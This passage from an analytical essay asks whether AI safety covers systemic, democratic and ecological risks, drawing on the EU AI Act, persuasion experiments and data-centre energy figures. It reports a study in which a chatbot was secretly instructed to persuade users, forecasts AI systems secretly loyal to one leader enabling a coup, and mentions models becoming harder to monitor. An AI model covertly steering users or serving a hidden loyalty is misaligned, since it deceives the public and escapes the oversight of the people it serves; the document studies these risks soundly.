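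An invented example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose 20 banks each use an AI model to decide who gets a loan. Regulators accept a 1% chance each year that a bank's model goes badly wrong, and every bank just meets that limit. The economy can cope with four such failures in a year, but five or more cause a crisis.

If the 20 banks use separate models that fail independently, the chance of a crisis in a given year is the chance of at least 5 failures. The chance of exactly 5 is the number of ways to choose 5 banks out of 20, which is 15,504, times 0.01⁵ × 0.99¹⁵, or about 0.0000013. Adding the chances of 6 to 20 failures brings the total to about 0.0000014. If all 20 banks use one model and its faults hit them all at once, the chance is 1%.

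| Arrangement | Chance that a given bank's model fails in a year | Average failures a year | Chance of a crisis in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 separate models | 1% | 0.2 | About 1 in 730,000 |
| Separate models with one shared component, which causes a tenth of each bank's risk | 1% | 0.2 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| One shared model | 1% | 0.2 | 1 in 100 |

A regulator who inspected the banks one at a time would record the same 1% in every row. The middle row is probably the most realistic, because suppliers train their models on overlapping data, so products from different companies may not fail independently. Bank supervisors learned a similar lesson from the 2008 financial crisis. They had mostly checked whether each bank was sound, and afterwards they put much more effort into macroprudential supervision, which looks at the banking system as a whole.

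A harder case than the banking example is one in which nothing breaks. Suppose 10 million people vote in a referendum, and 6 million of them have asked the same AI assistant about it. Every answer is accurate, but the assistant tends to give the arguments for "yes" first, which raises each user's chance of voting yes by one percentage point. That moves about 60,000 votes from "no" to "yes", so a proposal that would have lost by 100,000 votes passes by 20,000.

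It isn't obvious that this is a harm, since newspapers move votes too. Arguably it is one, because nobody chose the slant and no rival source offset it, so an accident of design decided a public question. If so, the voters are harmed jointly, and no one reading a single conversation would find the harm. One could reply that each conversation contributes a tiny share of it. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because of what it does together with other acts, even if nobody could perceive its effect alone. On that view, a tester should look for very small effects in each product.

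### Stricter limits on each product

A regulator could respond by tightening the limits. In the banking example, a limit ten times stricter would cut the chance of a crisis with one shared model from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. But to bring the risk down to that of 20 separate models, the limit would have to be about 7,300 times stricter, and no amount of testing before release could show that a model met it.

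The regulator could get the same tenfold improvement, without making any model more reliable, by allowing no more than four banks to share a model. There would then be five models, and a crisis would require at least two to fail in the same year. At the old limit of 1%, the chance of that is about 1 in 1,000. This rule would apply to the market as a whole, and testing individual products could not replace it.

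A stronger version of the reply would set each product's limit by how many people depend on it. That is sensible, but the regulator would first need to know who else uses the product and what would happen if they all lost it at once. Those are facts about the whole system, so anyone who gives this reply has accepted the composition argument.

Stricter limits would help even less with the referendum. A trial with 1,000 people would almost certainly miss a shift of one percentage point, and detecting it reliably would take nearly 80,000. Even then, the regulator would have to decide how much slant to allow, which depends on how close the vote is and how many people use the assistant. If a second, equally popular assistant leaned towards "no" by the same amount, a strict limit would ban both, even though their effects would roughly cancel out.

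Product limits still have one large practical advantage because every product has an owner whom a regulator can order to fix it. Nobody owns the banks' dependence on one supplier or public opinion. The composition argument shows that someone has to assess the whole as well as the parts, but not that the engineers who test chatbots are the right people to do it, or that both jobs belong to one field.

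### Safety in the wording of the AI Act

The purposes of the Act in the European Commission's *Article 1* include a high level of protection for health, safety and the fundamental rights in the EU's Charter, "including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection". Democracy and the environment are listed under fundamental rights rather than safety, which suggests that the lawmakers did not think of a healthy democracy as part of safety. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a summary for the public, makes the separation clearer. The Act addresses risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and it "also" aims to protect democracy, the rule of law and the environment.

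The definition of systemic risk also lists safety as one item alongside public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It left both passages unchanged but rewrote the definition of a "safety component". Under the new definition, a component performs a safety function if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of persons or property. This is close to the engineers' narrow sense of harm, but it leaves out the environment.

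This is decent evidence that European law treats safety as distinct from democracy and ecosystems, though lawyers also list overlapping items to make sure they cover everything. At the least, the Act shows lawmakers can protect democracy and the environment from AI without calling either a safety matter.

Article 3(65) requires a systemic risk to be "specific to" high-impact capabilities, which are those of the most advanced models. A model's risks can therefore stop being systemic when a competitor releases something better, even if the model can still help someone make a pathogen. The preamble differs slightly. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, a law firm's copy of one of its paragraphs, says a model should count as presenting systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". On that wording, popularity alone might be enough,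 but a preamble can't override the articles.

In practice, regulators start from computing power. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, this threshold should change as hardware and algorithms improve. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act builds uncertainty about systemic risk into the law, as a flexible legal category, rather than resolving it. This uncertainty makes the definition hard to apply to a new case, although a fixed list of dangers would probably have become outdated.

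### The Code of Practice's list

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part about systemic risk. Every company that signs this part must assess four risks:

- The model helps someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, or contributes to such an accident.
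- People lose the ability to direct, change or shut down the model.
- The model enables large and sophisticated cyberattacks.
- The model enables "harmful manipulation", the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do.

Only the entry on manipulation mentions democratic processes. The referendum assistant probably falls outside it, because nobody planned to persuade anyone.

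Earlier drafts had a longer list. The first, from November 2024, contained a "Taxonomy of systemic risks" with six types, including large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research. The *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) invited comments on this taxonomy. By the third draft, in March 2025, discrimination had moved to a secondary list of risks for companies to consider. The final Code gives discrimination as an example of a risk to think about and lists automated AI research among the capabilities that could be a source of risk.

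The secondary list is broad, covering the environment, democratic processes, public mental health, the concentration of power and "non-human welfare". But a company has to act on one of these risks only if it finds that the risk meets the Act's definition. Damage to a wetland that a data centre dries out would have trouble qualifying, because it comes from water use rather than anything specific to what the model can do. Chain reactions, which are central to the financial sense of "systemic", are only a "contributing" feature in the Code, so a risk can be systemic without them.

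The Code also treats the two lists differently. For the four named risks, the company must define measurable levels of danger based on the model's capabilities. For the others, it may use different criteria if such levels are unsuitable. In both cases, the company sets the test for whether its own risks are acceptable and justifies the result to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Davis, writing in 1976, wanted the public or its representatives to judge whether risks were acceptable.

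This document uses "safety" in two senses. The chapter's title covers all four named risks, but inside the chapter "risks to safety" is just one of five types, alongside risks to public health, public security, fundamental rights and society. The meaning of "systemic" also differs between documents. Bengio and colleagues discuss versions of all four of the EU's named systemic risks, but they put them under malicious use and malfunctions rather than in their systemic category.

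The safety chapter's lead drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the systemic risk rules. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to update the threshold or find other ways to limit the duties to the most advanced models.

Those duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate companies or fine them over general-purpose models until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address as cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights, a list that omits weapons and adds rights.

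The amendments of July 2026 postponed the Act's separate rules for "high-risk" uses until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the product. Those rules cover software that sorts emergency patients, so the EU can't yet apply them to the hospital's triage chatbot, although it can already fine the developer of a powerful model over systemic risk.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent incidents, including how many there had been and where they had affected the EU. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Uuk (2026) describes these questions in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, along with an open letter urging the EU to use its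 full powers, up to fines and removal from the market. The letter's examples of systemic risk are cyberattacks and loss of control.

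## Democracy as something AI safety protects

People who want AI safety to cover democracy usually rely on an argument like this one:

1. AI can damage democratic institutions.
2. Damage to democratic institutions is a harm.
3. AI safety means preventing harms from AI.
4. So protecting democracy from AI is part of AI safety.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's Safety Conception holds roughly that safety means preventing harms from AI, and they name distortions of the democratic process among the topics that clearly belong to the field. But the argument that AI safety therefore includes protecting democracy works only if "harm" means the same thing throughout. Someone could agree that AI harms democracy in a loose sense and that safety means preventing harm in the engineers' strict sense, and still reject the conclusion.

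### How far chatbots can change voters' minds

Researchers have measured chatbots' effect on voters' opinions far better than the other ways AI might damage a democracy.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 British adults to discuss politics with one of 19 language models. Each participant rated their agreement with a statement on one of 707 political issues from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated the statement again. A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o raised average agreement by nearly 12 points on this scale compared with a control group. In a follow-up one month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

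The models were most persuasive when they filled a conversation with checkable claims. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point. The researchers estimated that a model using every technique that helped would shift people's views by 15.9 points on average. Nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition. The inaccuracy looks like a side effect, because a model told to make things up produced more false claims but was no more persuasive.

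The researchers also took a small model that anyone can download and had a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies at each turn. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial model. A model that small would probably fall outside the EU's rules on systemic risk.

Before the 2024 election, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans chat with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the candidate it argued for rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of that increase lasted a month. The effect was larger, reaching double digits, in a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature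 Asia, 2025), so the results may not carry over to an ordinary campaign.

For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paid 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, to research the issues in advance and then argue with members of the public by text. The AI models still beat them by 4.6 points. When the researchers held an AI to human typing speed and message length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching, so the advantage seems to come from the volume of information. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

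### A chatbot that brings up politics by itself

All these participants had agreed to talk about politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion on people who hadn't. They built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for everyday tasks for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some used a version secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used the normal chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

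| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift in a hypothetical yes/no vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Plausible range for the vote shift | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The hidden persuasion missed much of the group. After five weeks, only a third had seen basic income mentioned, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home screen, but 40% still never saw a mention. People whose earlier chats had offered the most openings for persuasion later had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded, perhaps because a passing mention is much weaker than a sustained argument.

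Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with open persuasion probably overstate the danger to democracies. That seems right when a company quietly changes a chatbot's instructions. But they deliberately kept the chatbot restrained and changed only its instructions. A company could also train a model to persuade, or push on many issues at once, though outsiders would detect this more easily.

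Their one-point estimate happens to match the shift assumed in the invented referendum, where 6 million people asked a slanted assistant for advice. The two numbers aren't quite comparable, because the experiment measured the shift among people whose views the chatbot argued against, whereas an assistant that favours "yes" can win new votes only from people who would otherwise have voted no. If half of the 6 million already favoured "yes", a one-point shift among the rest would move 30,000 votes instead of 60,000. That would reverse a defeat by 50,000 votes but not one by 100,000. In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) describes this kind of influence as very little power over each voter but possibly a great deal over an evenly divided electorate.

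There is less evidence from real elections. Fortune (2025) describes a study of 16 million chatbot answers about an American election, in which some models changed their answers when users mentioned, for example, that they were Democrats or Hispanic. The study did not measure how anyone voted. Few people seem to ask chatbots about elections. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, elections and voting made up about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections. About one conversation in 10,000 was a request for advice on how to vote, which may still be a lot of conversations. None of these studies shows that a chatbot has changed the result of an election, and this would be very hard to show because nobody can rerun an election without the chatbot.

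### Why persuasion isn't the same as damage

Even if a chatbot did change an election result, that alone wouldn't show that it damaged democracy. Argyle points out in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that democratic governments depend on persuasion to win and keep authority. A volunteer who persuades a neighbour to change her vote is taking part in democracy, and a 12-point shift on a rating scale could come from a chatbot giving people good reasons they hadn't heard before.

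An AI can also affect democracy without persuading anyone. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which one person in a heated online political conversation had an AI assistant that suggested better ways to phrase messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let their opponents speak. Nobody's policy views changed, so measuring only persuasion would have missed these effects.

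The size of a persuasion effect is a poor measure of damage. It matters more whether the claims were true, whether people knew someone was trying to persuade them, and whether rivals could answer back. The 2026 experiments give some reason for concern about truth, because Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no connection between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that it had lied or made things up. They also point out that even if every campaign had equal access to the best persuasive AI, the companies supplying it could decide which positions their models argue for. But cheap persuasion could also help small charities compete with richer rivals.

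Someone could use AI to damage democratic institutions even if chatbots failed to persuade voters, for example by purging the electoral roll or jailing opponents.

### What the harm is, and compared with what

Engineers can treat an injury as a harm without consulting voters because nobody is in favour of injuries, but nearly every change to a democracy has supporters and opponents. For example, an election office might use AI to find voters who have moved away and remove them from the roll. If the software correctly removes 9,900 names and wrongly removes 100 people who still live there, one party could say the office has protected the election while the other says it has stopped citizens from voting. An engineer can measure both numbers, but measuring them doesn't settle whether the democracy is better or worse off.

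The answer also depends on the baseline, which should vary with the kind of damage. Hackenburg and colleagues note that much existing political advocacy is selective or misleading, so a chatbot that gets a fifth of its claims wrong might still leave voters better informed than the leaflets it replaced.

| Kind of damage | What to compare it with | Why people might not call it damage |
|---|---|---|
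| False beliefs | The accuracy of what voters would otherwise have read | Many political claims have no agreed answer |
| Lost trust | How far the institution deserves trust | Distrust of a dishonest institution is healthy |
| Concentrated power | Who held power before, and who could stop them | Supporters may want a leader who faces fewer obstacles |
| Lost human influence | How much citizens' choices used to affect what happened | The decisions may turn out better |

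Distrust of a chatbot can help or harm people. In the basic-income experiment, people with the secretly persuasive chatbot were slightly more likely to call it biased and less inclined to keep using it. Their suspicion was correct and protected them. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told some participants that ChatGPT was biased towards the party they opposed. This warning made the chatbot less persuasive when it tried to correct their economic misconceptions, even though it had been instructed to stay truthful. In that case, distrust probably kept some people from learning something true.

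Concentrated power is the easiest of the four to call a harm, at least in its extreme form, because almost everyone would agree that a coup damages democracy. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a small group seize a state without much human help. A coup has always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. AI systems loyal to one leader, perhaps secretly, would remove that check. This is a forecast about capable future systems, so it lacks the experimental support that the claims about persuasion have.

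### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower loss in which nobody seizes power. They argue that economies, cultures and states mostly serve people's interests, though far from perfectly, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need human work. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and clerks has a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content. If AI does the work instead, the government has less reason to do this, and citizens have less power to insist on it.

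This weakening becomes a catastrophe because AI follows existing bad incentives more effectively than people did, and because decline in one area spreads to others. For example, companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to influence lawmakers. In the end, people can no longer command resources or affect what happens to them, and may not even be able to get what they need to survive.

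The main historical evidence in the chapter on states is the "rentier state", which lives mostly on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its citizens. Such governments have often been less answerable to their people. Norway is a counterexample, since it has earned a great deal from oil since the 1970s and remained thoroughly democratic. One could reply that Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and that it still taxes its people and needs their labour. If so, the case is some evidence that strong institutions can survive when a state depends less on its citizens, but little evidence about what would happen if it didn't depend on them at all.

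The scenario also assumes that AI will keep improving until it can replace people almost everywhere. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that such accounts all assume uninterrupted technological progress, and criticises the mechanisms in two of them, including this one. Recent progress makes the assumption easier to accept than it was in January 2025, when the scenario was published. It is less clear that governments would hand over authority as fast as AI became able to use it.

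The most awkward part of the paper for the argument about democracy is its milder scenario, "relative disempowerment". The state runs better than before, with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. Elections continue, but politicians increasingly rely on AI to advise them, write the laws and explain what the laws mean, and citizens find it harder and harder to change anything. Whether this is a harm depends on what democracy is for. Someone who values it for good government may see an improvement, while someone who values self-government sees a loss that better services can't make up for. Kulveit and colleagues don't settle this, because they set aside the question of whether existing systems are just.

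One way to handle such disagreements is to use a very thin definition of democracy. The political scientist Adam Przeworski defined it as a system in which parties lose elections. Rival parties can accept this definition because each wants the other to be able to lose. Damage would then mean anything that makes it harder for voters to remove a government, such as false vote counts, a coup or jailed opponents. The electoral roll case also becomes clearer, since the test is whether the wrongly removed voters could decide who wins. However, the definition does not cover the damage in a country where governments still lose elections but the winners no longer decide much.

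### Illegitimate power that injures nobody

Even if everyone agreed on what damages a democracy, protecting it might not mean preventing harm. Suppose the council in the hospital example does lose its say over who gets treated first. The supplier sets the ranking rule and keeps it secret, but the chatbot works so well that injuries fall from four a year to one. Although no patient is worse off, the residents never agreed to let a software company decide the ranking.

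Lazar's work on AI and political philosophy explains what has gone wrong. His lecture on governing the "Algorithmic City" (Lazar, 2024, *Lecture I*) treats platforms and AI systems as ways for some people to exercise power over others. Jørgensen (2023), in *Comments on Seth Lazar's 'Algorithmic Governance and Political Philosophy'*, reduces Lazar's test of such power to three questions: whether it serves the right ends, whether its holders use it in the right way, and whether they have the right to use it at all. Three fewer injuries a year count towards the right ends, but they don't give the supplier any right to decide.

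In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Jake Stone and Brent Mittelstadt also complain that research on automated decisions often confuses legitimacy with accuracy, fairness, efficiency or public acceptance. On their view, the hospital couldn't fix the problem by showing that the chatbot was more accurate than the nurses, or even that patients liked it.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini concede that questions of power and legitimacy "are not naturally posed in the language of harm reduction". They say that their definition, the Safety Conception, leaves out such questions, in reply to a possible objection that it is so broad that it covers every moral question about AI. They therefore can't easily withdraw the concession when someone asks whether safety covers democracy. In a footnote they add that safety research takes for granted that an outcome is harmful and that researchers can measure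 it. If so, somebody else has to decide whether the council has suffered a harm before safety researchers start work.

A defender of the broad definition can first reply that losing a say in how others govern you is itself a harm, because it sets back something that matters. That is plausible, and it brings the hospital back within the definition. But if every wrongful use of power is a harm, "preventing harm" comes close to meaning "preventing anything wrong", which is the triviality Harding and Kirk-Giannini wanted to avoid. The reply also brings back the problem of scoring a council's authority on the same scale as injuries.

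The other reply treats accountability as a safeguard. A supplier that answers to nobody may run the queue well this year and badly in five years, and by then the council will have lost the means to intervene. This fits safety engineering well, because it gives engineers a reason to protect the council's authority without counting the loss of that authority as a harm in itself. But the reason is only as strong as the prediction that the supplier may do worse later. If the supplier could prove that it would always run the queue well, the safety case for the council's authority would disappear, but Lazar's objection would remain. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) would bring power into the definition directly by making safety a matter of who can take irreversible decisions, but harm would then no longer be the idea that unifies the field.

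Safety measures can create a problem of legitimacy. Lazar observes that when a company trains a chatbot to refuse certain requests, it is also using the model to govern its users. Suppose a company worried about false election claims blocks every question about politics. Its chatbot would spread fewer falsehoods, so the policy could pass as a success if only harms were counted. But a handful of employees would have decided what millions of people may ask the chatbot about an election.

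The objection therefore defeats only part of the original argument. False vote counts and coups set back the interests of identifiable people, so preventing them can count as safety work on almost any broad definition. Preventing an unaccountable system that serves everyone well counts only if "harm" is defined very broadly.

### Democracy as its own judge

Letting the public decide which risks are acceptable, as Davis wanted, creates a further difficulty. It works for a ladder, but with a risk to democracy, the public would be using democratic procedures to judge whether those same procedures still work. Lazar and Alondra Nelson's 2023 editorial in *Science*, "AI safety on whose terms?", raises the question of who sets the terms, and a risk to democracy threatens the public's means of setting them.

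Suppose a parliament limits how far AI assistants may slant their answers about politics. A popular assistant then tells its users that the limit is censorship, and a year later they vote to abolish it. The vote might show that citizens find the slant acceptable, or that the slant swayed their vote. In the basic-income experiment, a single open conversation shifted answers to a yes/no question by 21 points, so a large majority could have either explanation. The opposite mistake is also possible. A government that is losing an argument could declare its opponents' chatbots a danger to democracy and ban them with the support of a genuine majority.

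Democracies already contain some circularity. Parliaments set the rules for their own elections, and courts decide how far their own powers reach. This circularity is tolerable when only part of the system is damaged, because the undamaged parts can check the rest. For example, independent newspapers can report on a slanted AI assistant, as long as people still read them. Setting the limit early, before most voters use the technology, also helps. But voters who had been using it for years would decide any later change to the limit.

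Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* that reasonably competent members of a political community must be able to work out whether those who hold power are using it legitimately and with proper authority. This condition doesn't depend on what the majority decides. On this view, a vote to accept a secret ranking rule would count for little, because the voters couldn't know what they were accepting.

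Constitutions can turn a condition like this into law. In 2009, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled against the voting computers that some districts had used in the 2005 federal election. The court held that ordinary citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election without specialist knowledge, which these machines didn't allow. Nobody had shown that the computers miscounted, and the court let the result stand. The judges applied a rule older than the technology, so they didn't have to ask voters whether they minded or establish any harm.

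This is the best way out of the circle, but it isn't complete. The question of what gave anyone the right to approve the constitution leads back to the general problem of political authority, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) describes as whether anyone has the right to impose binding directives on people who disagree. Majorities can also rewrite constitutions, as Hungary's governing party did in 2011 with its two-thirds majority in parliament. Germany bars amendments to its basic democratic principles, which protects them better but leaves unelected judges to decide what those principles require of a new technology.

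Constitutional rules work best on procedures that people can watch. Citizens can watch officials count ballots, but not millions of private conversations with an AI assistant. To catch covert persuasion, Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors ask the assistant the same political questions every week and publish any change in its answers. A constitution could require such audits. It would be much harder to write a rule against the gradual loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which every election takes place on time and officials count every vote correctly, but the result matters a little less each year.

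## Ecological systems as something AI safety protects

Engineering standards already count damage to the environment as a harm, alongside damage to health and property. People who want AI safety to cover ecosystems therefore don't have to establish this first, whereas people who want it to cover democracy have to argue that a weakened parliament is a harm. It is less clear how much environmental damage the standards' writers had in mind.

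### Spills and ordinary use

Suppose the hospital's triage chatbot runs in a data centre beside a river. A diesel tank for the backup generators splits, and the fuel kills the fish downstream. A safety engineer would treat that as an accident to prevent. The data centre also evaporates river water to cool its computers, as its designers intended, and by late August a wetland further downstream has dried out.

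ISO/IEC's definition of harm seems to cover both cases, since it doesn't require a fault. Engineers also protect people from machines that work properly. For example, the noise of a working chainsaw is a safety matter because it can deafen the person holding it.

But ISO also publishes a separate guide to environmental issues in product standards, covering subjects such as energy and materials over a product's life. This suggests that its members see most ordinary resource use as a related but separate subject. The usual formula for risk also fits ordinary use badly, because the evaporation is certain. The uncertainty is about how much water the wetland can lose and how much everyone else will take from the river. Inspecting the data centre can't answer those questions, so somebody has to set a limit for the river as a whole.

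### A limit on the total

Earth scientists have tried to set limits of this kind for the whole planet. In *Planetary Boundaries*, Rockström, Steffen and colleagues (2009) identified nine processes that keep the Earth's environment stable, such as the climate and the nitrogen cycle, and proposed numerical limits for seven of them. They called the range within the limits a "safe operating space for humanity". Their benchmark was the Holocene, the last 10,000 years or so, when a fairly steady climate allowed people to develop farming and complex societies.

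The limits depend on a distinction between thresholds and boundaries. A threshold is a fact about nature, such as the point at which an ice sheet begins an abrupt decline. A boundary is a number that people choose, at what they consider a safe distance from the danger. For atmospheric carbon dioxide, Rockström and colleagues placed the zone of uncertainty between 350 and 550 parts per million and set the boundary at the cautious end, 350. They wrote that a boundary's position depends on how much risk "the global community is willing to take". This applies the engineers' idea of acceptable risk to the planet, and it also leaves open who speaks for the community.

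The 2009 paper estimated that humanity had crossed three boundaries. The *Planetary Health Check* (2026), an annual assessment from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), puts the number at seven. Globaia's *Planetary Boundaries* (2026) lists them as climate change, the condition of living nature, land use, fresh water, nitrogen and phosphorus, ocean acidification, and "novel entities" such as synthetic chemicals. Only the ozone layer and airborne particles remain within their limits. Sangomla's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (2026) places climate change, the condition of living nature, nitrogen and phosphorus, and novel entities in the high-risk zone.

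The rise from three to seven partly reflects changes in measurement. Globaia warns that each edition uses its own definitions, so a reading can move "because the science moved rather than because the planet did". In 2009 the freshwater limit was 4,000 cubic kilometres a year, and global use was below it. Later assessments measure how much land has unusually high or low river flow or soil moisture. Some processes have no known global threshold, so their boundaries mark the level at which local damage adds up to something serious. Even so, these limits are far more definite than anything available for democracy.

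"Safe" here describes the state of a planet. Atmospheric carbon dioxide passed 350 parts per million in the late 1980s. Cars, cattle and computers have all added to the excess since then, but no single one of them caused it. The composition argument about the referendum also applies to this case, because small effects can add up even when nothing fails.

### From one prompt to the total

Several developers have published figures for the environmental impact of a single use of a chatbot. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, took measurements on Google's computers and collected two competitors' figures. Emissions are in grams of carbon dioxide equivalent, which counts other greenhouse gases as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect.

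| Developer | What the figure describes | Energy | Water | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Median text prompt to Gemini | 0.24 watt-hours | 0.26 mL | 0.03 g |
| OpenAI | Average ChatGPT prompt | 0.34 watt-hours | 0.3 mL | Not given |
| Mistral | A 400-token reply, roughly 300 words | Not given | 45 mL | 1.14 g |

Mistral's water figure is over 170 times Google's, mostly because the companies measured different things. Mistral's comes from a life-cycle assessment. Google counted the water that cools its data centres. *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops* (Mukherjee, 2026) points out that this omits the water that power plants use to generate the electricity. Google also left out the training of the model, outside networks and the user's own device, and it took credit for the clean power it buys. OpenAI gave no method.

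OpenAI alone has over a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Suppose a billion people each send ten text prompts a day, and each prompt has the same environmental footprint as Google's median prompt. Those 3.65 trillion prompts a year would use about 0.9 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 900 million kilowatt-hours, of electricity and enough cooling water to fill 380 Olympic swimming pools. They would emit about 110,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

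This chatbot use would account for only about 0.2% of the electricity used by the world's data centres in 2025, which the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts at 485 TWh. The agency also estimates that if a simple AI text query replaced every ordinary internet search, the queries would use less than 4 TWh a year. So the popular version of the argument, that billions of small questions to a chatbot add up to an ecological disaster, doesn't hold for text.

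The IEA reports that when AI generates video, reasons at length or carries out a multi-step job as an agent, it can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as it does to answer a simple question.

| What each of a billion people does daily | Energy for each task | Total in a year | Share of data centres' 2025 use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten text prompts | 0.24 watt-hours | 0.9 TWh | 0.2% |
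| One task that takes 100 times as much energy | 24 watt-hours | 9 TWh | 2% |
| One task that takes 1,000 times as much energy | 240 watt-hours | 88 TWh | 18% |

By Google's comparison, the heaviest task in the table uses about as much energy as watching television for two and a half hours. Few people would call that a danger to the planet, but a billion people doing the task once a day would use roughly as much electricity as Finland.

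The IEA projects that data centres will use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. Their share in 2025 was about 1.7%, based on the world total of 28,600 TWh in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). The data centre figures cover email, films and banking as well as AI, but the agency expects AI-focused data centres to triple their electricity use by 2030. It projects that data centres will emit around 350 million tonnes in 2035, twice the present level and about 2% of the power sector's emissions.

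To compare these emissions with the climate boundary, we can convert tonnes into parts per million of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. One part per million weighs about 7.8 billion tonnes, and roughly half of what people emit stays in the air. So 350 million tonnes would raise the concentration by about 0.02 parts per million in a year, compared with a yearly rise of about 2.5 from all causes. A single Gemini prompt raises it by around two billionths of a billionth of a part per million. If every data centre closed tomorrow, the concentration would still be nearly 80 parts per million over the boundary.

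### Dividing up the damage

An activity that causes a small share of a global excess can still cause a large share of a local one, and water is the clearest example. In *Safe and just Earth system boundaries*, Rockström, Gupta and colleagues (2023) argue that global limits can be unsuitable for fresh water. They propose keeping human changes to any river's monthly flow below 20%.

Suppose the river beside the data centre would naturally carry a million cubic metres in August, which puts the limit at 200,000. Farms take 150,000, the town takes 30,000 and the new data centre takes 40,000, and none of it flows back. The total is 220,000, which is 20,000 over the limit.

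Total water use would fall below the limit if any one of the data centre, the town or the farms stopped drawing water, so by that test each is fully responsible for drying out the wetland. The farmers will reply, correctly, that the river was fine until the data centre arrived, but assigning responsibility that way gives whoever came first a permanent right to 90% of the safe amount. A third method is to divide responsibility by use, so that everyone cuts back by the same 9%. The data centre then has to save about 3,600 cubic metres in August and the farms about 13,600. The data centre's engineers could design for a target like that, but they couldn't design for an instruction to protect the wetland.

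Researchers have already divided planetary limits in a similar way for the food sector. *Identifying the safe operating space for food systems* calculates a budget for the world's food production as a share of each planetary boundary, and finds that production exceeds its budget for all nine. Food production is the main cause of the breach for at least four boundaries, including fresh water and land.

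A budget for AI would be harder to draw up. Data centres serve many purposes, and a farm that uses AI to plan its irrigation would appear in two budgets. The bigger difficulty is deciding how large AI's share should be. A large share for food is justified because people starve without it. If the budget is based on past use, AI gets almost nothing, since it barely existed as an industry when the limits were crossed. If it is based on usefulness, someone has to compare the value of a triage chatbot with that of a field of wheat and a million generated videos. Dividing the limits into shares makes a vague complaint measurable, but the result depends on a judgement about what AI is worth.

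### Power stations, environmental law and savings elsewhere

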